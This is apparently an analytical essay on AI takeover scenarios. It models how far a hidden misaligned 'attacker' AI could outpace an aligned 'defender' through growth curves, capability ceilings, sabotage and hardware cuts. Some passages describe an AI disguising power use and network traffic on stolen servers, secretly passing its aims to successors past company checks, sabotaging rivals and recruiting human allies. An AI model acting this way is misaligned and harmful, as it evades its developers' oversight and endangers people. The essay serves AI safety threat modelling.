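A pause by the attacker would help the defender greatly, and more so if it came early. The defender in the earlier example started 13 weeks behind and spends two weeks checking each generation. If the attacker stopped after its first generation, the defender would catch up 15 weeks later. If the attacker stopped after its fifth, the defender would need 23 weeks and would face a far more capable opponent during that time.

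A commenter on Manheim's post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* described a tabletop exercise in which people played AI systems. The commenter reported that the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves rapidly because they did not expect to be able to control the result. This is some evidence that informed people find Salib's argument plausible, but human players made these decisions, so they don't show what a real AI would do.

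An attacker might go ahead anyway for several reasons. Commenters on *truepath's shortform* suggested that an AI may find it much easier to extend its own abilities than to align a new kind of mind, and that simple aims may be easier to preserve. If so, an attacker with simple aims would check its successors faster than a defender that has to preserve complicated human values. Salib's point about parameters weakens this argument, since even a simple aim may be hard to find among a trained network's parameters.

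One of these commenters also thought that an AI might gamble on improving itself if it were certain to fail otherwise, because a successor that might share some of its aims is better than nothing. An attacker that knows a defender is catching up is in this position. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim.

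Salib thinks AIs could avoid a race by agreeing not to improve themselves, since there may be only a few of them and they might be able to inspect each other's code. A hidden attacker would find it difficult to join such an agreement, because letting the defender inspect its code would reveal its location.

An attacker that checks its successors may still keep its lead. A commenter on Manheim's post accepted that careful self-improvement is slower than the careless kind, but guessed that once an AI can solve problems that take the best people a year, a lead of a few months would let it be careful and still improve faster than its competitors. This fits the growth law when p is well above 1, but not when growth is exponential or slower.

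A mistake in building a successor also has different consequences for the two sides. If the defender's successor turns out to have the wrong aims, the defender's backers have lost their defender and gained a second attacker. If a reckless attacker builds a successor with different aims from its own, it has failed by its own standards, but the defender's backers may still face a new and more capable attacker. They would benefit mainly if the two AIs fought each other or the new one happened to be harmless.

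An attacking AI inside a company may not control its own pace. Its developers decide when to train the next model and how long to test it, so the company's checks delay the attacker too. It could refuse to help, but the developers could try to train the refusal out of it or give the work to another model. It could instead do the work and secretly try to pass on its aims, but then it would have to hide this from the company's checks as well as check the new model itself.

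### What hiding costs the attacker

An attacker in hiding faces obstacles that the defender does not. Improving its hardware would be one of the safer ways to become more capable, because faster chips are less likely than new training to change its aims. But Salib notes that this could involve many physical actions, perhaps even building a chip factory, which would make it easier for people to discover and stop the attacker.

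The attacker also has to keep the hardware it already has. An AI spread over stolen servers would have to disguise its power use and network traffic and replace machines whenever their owners noticed. Large training runs would be especially hard to hide because they keep many chips busy at once. Nobody has measured how much compute it would take to stay hidden and replace lost machines.

The defender's safety share should therefore be compared with everything the attacker uses for checking and hiding. Suppose both have the same hardware, growth is exponential and λ is 1. The defender devotes 20% to safety. The attacker devotes 10% to checking its successors and loses 30% of the rest to hiding, leaving 63% for capability research. The defender then grows 1.27 times as fast and makes up a three-month lag in about 11 months. If the attacker is inside a company that trusts it and pays for its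 hardware, it has much less to hide. If the 10% for checks were its only overhead, it would grow faster than the defender and the gap would widen.

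## Can the attacker act before the defender catches up?

A defender that takes 11 months to make up a three-month lag has to survive those 11 months. If the attacker can seize control in the sixth month, the defender's faster growth comes too late. The defender's backers therefore need to know how long the attacker will be able to act and how large the gap will be during that time.

### Takeoff length and lag

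The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the length of a takeoff with the usual delay between rival projects. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises his view that leading projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. During the Cold War, the gap between the superpowers was about a month for sending a person into space and about five years for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the leader will very probably finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none need ever be far ahead.

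If takeoff lasts about a year, the leader may or may not be able to act before the follower catches up. In Bostrom's example, the leader is six months ahead. Its AI needs nine months to get from human level to the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and another three to become vastly more capable than people. By then the follower's takeoff has also begun, but its AI is still three months short of the point where it contributes most of its own improvement and growth speeds up. With a lag of three months instead of six, the follower would just have reached that point.

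*The polarity problem draft* makes a slightly different comparison, between the lag from the first power-seeking AI to the next and the time the first one needs to gain power. That time includes turning ability into control, because an AI could finish its takeoff inside a data centre and still control very little outside it. The draft adds the condition that the other systems are not yet well enough established to defend themselves.

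### A gap that opens and then closes

No real system can reach the asymptote of the p = 2 curve, so suppose growth stops at a ceiling, for example because no software can get more out of the available chips. The figures below come from adding this ceiling to the growth law, not from a published forecast. The attacker starts at a capability of 1, growing at a rate that would double it in four months. The defender is three months behind, and both stop growing at 100.

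The attacker reaches the ceiling after 5.7 months. From then on, only the defender improves.

| Months after the attacker reaches the ceiling | Defender's capability | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 36 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 |

The gap stays above a factor of 10 for about two and a half months after the attacker reaches the ceiling. The defender then closes the rest of the gap in about two weeks, because it has reached the steep part of the curve.

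At p = 2, the largest gap follows a simple formula:

peak relative gap = 1 + C × L/m,

where C is the ceiling as a multiple of the attacker's present capability and, as before, L is the lag and m the months to the asymptote, here 5.8.

| Ceiling | Lag | Peak gap | Time above a factor of 10 after the attacker reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 months | 6 | None |
| 100 | 1 month | 18 | 2 weeks |
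| 100 | 3 months | 53 | 2.5 months |
| 100 | 6 months | 105 | 5.5 months |
| 1,000 | 3 months | 521 | 2.9 months |

Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 makes the peak about ten times as high but adds less than two weeks to its duration. The defender follows the attacker's path, so it reaches the ceiling exactly one lag later, however high the ceiling is.

Growth would probably slow gradually near a ceiling instead of stopping at once. If the growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below the ceiling, the gap peaks at about 45 instead of 53 and stays above 10 for about as long. The feedback exponent affects the gap much more. At p = 1.5, the gap peaks at 13 and stays above 10 for only about two weeks after the attacker reaches the ceiling. With exponential growth, the gap never exceeds 1.68.

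### What does not speed up with software

The attacker has to act in the physical world to take over anything outside its data centre, and better software does not speed up everything there. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI will drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than those that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology.

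Suppose the attacker's plan depends on machines that it can design only after reaching the ceiling and that take four months to build and deploy. If the defender is three months behind, it reaches the ceiling a month before the machines are ready. If the machines take only one month, the attacker can use them while it is 36 times as capable as the defender. The attacker could start building earlier, but it would have to use worse designs and risk discovery while the defender was still close behind.

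Some delays hurt the defender more than the attacker. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If the defender's backers insist on approving each of its moves, it can respond only as fast as they decide, while an attacker with no human backers can act as soon as it is ready.

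The defender may also still be much weaker after it catches up in capability, because the attacker could use its three months alone at the ceiling to acquire money, weapons and allies, and to place copies of itself in many countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that beyond a certain point, a leader in AI could keep its advantage indefinitely or even increase it.

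### Would a few months be enough?

In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be as decisive as a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology was in the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a much shorter lead could matter as much with superintelligence because AI would compress decades of military research into a few years. If AI improves fast enough, he finds it plausible that a lead of only months would be enough.

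Military technology would have to advance 80 to 120 times as fast as usual to make 20 to 30 years of progress in three months. That speedup is about the top of the range behind Kokotajlo's estimate that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive. At ten times the usual speed, three months would bring only two and a half years of progress. The coalition also won with weapons it had already built and trained its soldiers to use, whereas an attacker that has just invented better weapons has only designs for them.

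Aschenbrenner's case that a lead of months could be decisive relies more on attacks that need little equipment. The first superintelligent systems might shut down older militaries by hacking, or threaten a country's leaders with a limited number of drones. He acknowledges that unknown scientific limits and many kinds of friction could slow such attacks. Hacking is the most worrying possibility for a defender that is three months behind, because an attacker in a data centre could start at once, without a factory. But the defender can begin repairing networks before it catches up, and every weakness it removes makes the attacker's lead less useful.

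*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a lead will be large enough to be decisive, since an AI that could overwhelm opponents with today's systems might not overwhelm opponents whose AI is only slightly behind. Military strength may also depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, in which case better AI would help without being decisive. Issawiki draws a similar distinction, guessing that even Christiano would expect a sudden takeover if someone dropped an AI capable of a fast takeoff into today's world, where nothing comparable could oppose it. A defender can therefore be useful without matching the attacker, but it must be close enough to resist.

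In a guest note to KatjaGrace's post, Christiano quantified the objection that a small group would have to out-invent the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. By the same reckoning, a group with 100 billion dollars would have to become about 100 times as productive. In the example with a ceiling of 100, the gap peaks only momentarily at roughly half that factor.

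One commenter objected that an attacker need not outproduce the world economy, since it could just defeat the major armies or steal what others produce. Christiano replied that even with a thousandfold gain, the billion-dollar team would be smaller than the world's militaries, and that theft would work only if the AI was better at it than everyone else. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in open conflict with a completely unprepared world, but said he would be surprised if the world was still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

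Other readers discussed the Spanish conquest of the Americas, in which Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Some attributed much of the conquerors' success to disease, hostages and the many local people who joined them. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find local allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. Such an attacker would not need its own factories, because its allies would already have weapons. It would have to wait for people to organise and fight, but it could start recruiting long before its lead peaked.

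### A small lead in the right field

Even a small overall lead could be enough if the attacker is ahead in the right field. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that an AI needs only one form of attack that overcomes the corresponding defences, so a relatively small edge may suffice in a field where attack is easier than defence, such as biological warfare. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that a defender has to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Treating capability as a single number is especially misleading here, because an attacker that is 1.7 times as capable as the defender overall might be unbeatable at one kind of attack, or might be behind in the only kind that would work.

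But the attacker also has to survive the effects of its own attack. If it depends on power stations that people run, destroying human society would cut off its electricity. Sotala concludes that destructive plans require the ability to rebuild afterwards, so the attacker would again face the slow work of building and running machines. A commenter on Sotala's post noted that this dependence on people will weaken as more infrastructure becomes automated. An attack that spares what the attacker needs, such as a takeover of computer networks, avoids the problem.

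The attacker's aims also matter. An AI that cares about people now alive would have to find a less destructive way to take control than one that cares only about calculating digits of pi, and this might require more ability.

An attacker with a large enough lead may still not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to take over the world. Katja Grace's readers disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a few bombs followed by quick resupply might have been enough, while another pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived far greater losses in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom expects an AI to be less cautious than a government. States rarely risk everything for a small chance of a much larger gain, because extra territory is worth less to them than what they already have. An AI might value each additional resource as much as the last. It would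 also have a reason to gamble if it expected the defender to catch up within weeks.

### When each side can slow the other

The analysis so far assumes that neither side interferes with the other's growth. In a real conflict, the attacker would try to slow the defender down. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that big companies with a technological lead often hold back their competitors, for example by lobbying for regulations that keep them out of the market. An attacker inside such a company could use the same methods, or break into the defender's data centres and damage its training runs. Every month of progress that the defender loses adds a month to its lag. If the attacker reached the ceiling and immediately stopped all of the defender's progress, the gap would stay at a factor of 53 until the defender could start again.

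A more capable attacker is probably better at sabotage, so a wider gap would help it widen the gap further. This could happen even if r is below 1 and the attacker's own growth is slowing.

The defender can interfere too, if it learns about the attacker in time. Suppose it cuts off 90% of the attacker's hardware, and the attacker then improves at a tenth of its former speed (λ = 1). The table uses the p = 2 example with a ceiling of 100, and the defender's own progress does not change.

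| When the defender makes the cut | Attacker reaches the ceiling | Defender reaches the ceiling | Attacker's largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Month 5.7 | Month 8.7 | 53-fold |
| Month 5.5 | Month 7.6 | Month 8.7 | 20-fold |
| Month 5 | Month 12.1 | Month 8.7 | 4.9-fold |
| Month 3 | Month 30 | Month 8.7 | 2.1-fold |

To reach the ceiling first, the defender must cut the attacker's chips to a tenth by about month 5.4. At month 5, the attacker is only 4.9 times as capable as the defender, so the backers might think they have plenty of time. A later cut still helps because it leaves the attacker with fewer chips to run copies of itself.

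Both sides therefore have reasons to act early. Aschenbrenner expects rival states to have a strong incentive to disable each other's AI data centres before one gains a lasting physical advantage, such as impenetrable missile defences. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that states will consider sabotage and military strikes if they fear subjugation by an opponent with better AI.

The time available for a response may also shrink from year to year. Gan examines what happens if a state secretly breaks an agreement to hold back its AI. In every version of the model that leaves the other side any time to respond, that time is shorter after two years than at the start. The other side has more time if it has a larger lead, because the state that broke the agreement has to catch up first. A defender that is already behind lacks that protection and has to detect the attacker's progress sooner.

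Rushing to catch up creates its own risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The defender's backers could make the same mistake by skipping checks on its successors.

An attempt to disable the attacker could also trigger the attack. Sotala argues that an AI facing immediate destruction might attack even if it was unsure whether it could rebuild afterwards, since it would have little to lose. So a defender that has found only half of the attacker's servers might do better to look for the rest before acting. But at month 5 of this example, waiting two weeks would more than double the attacker's lead.
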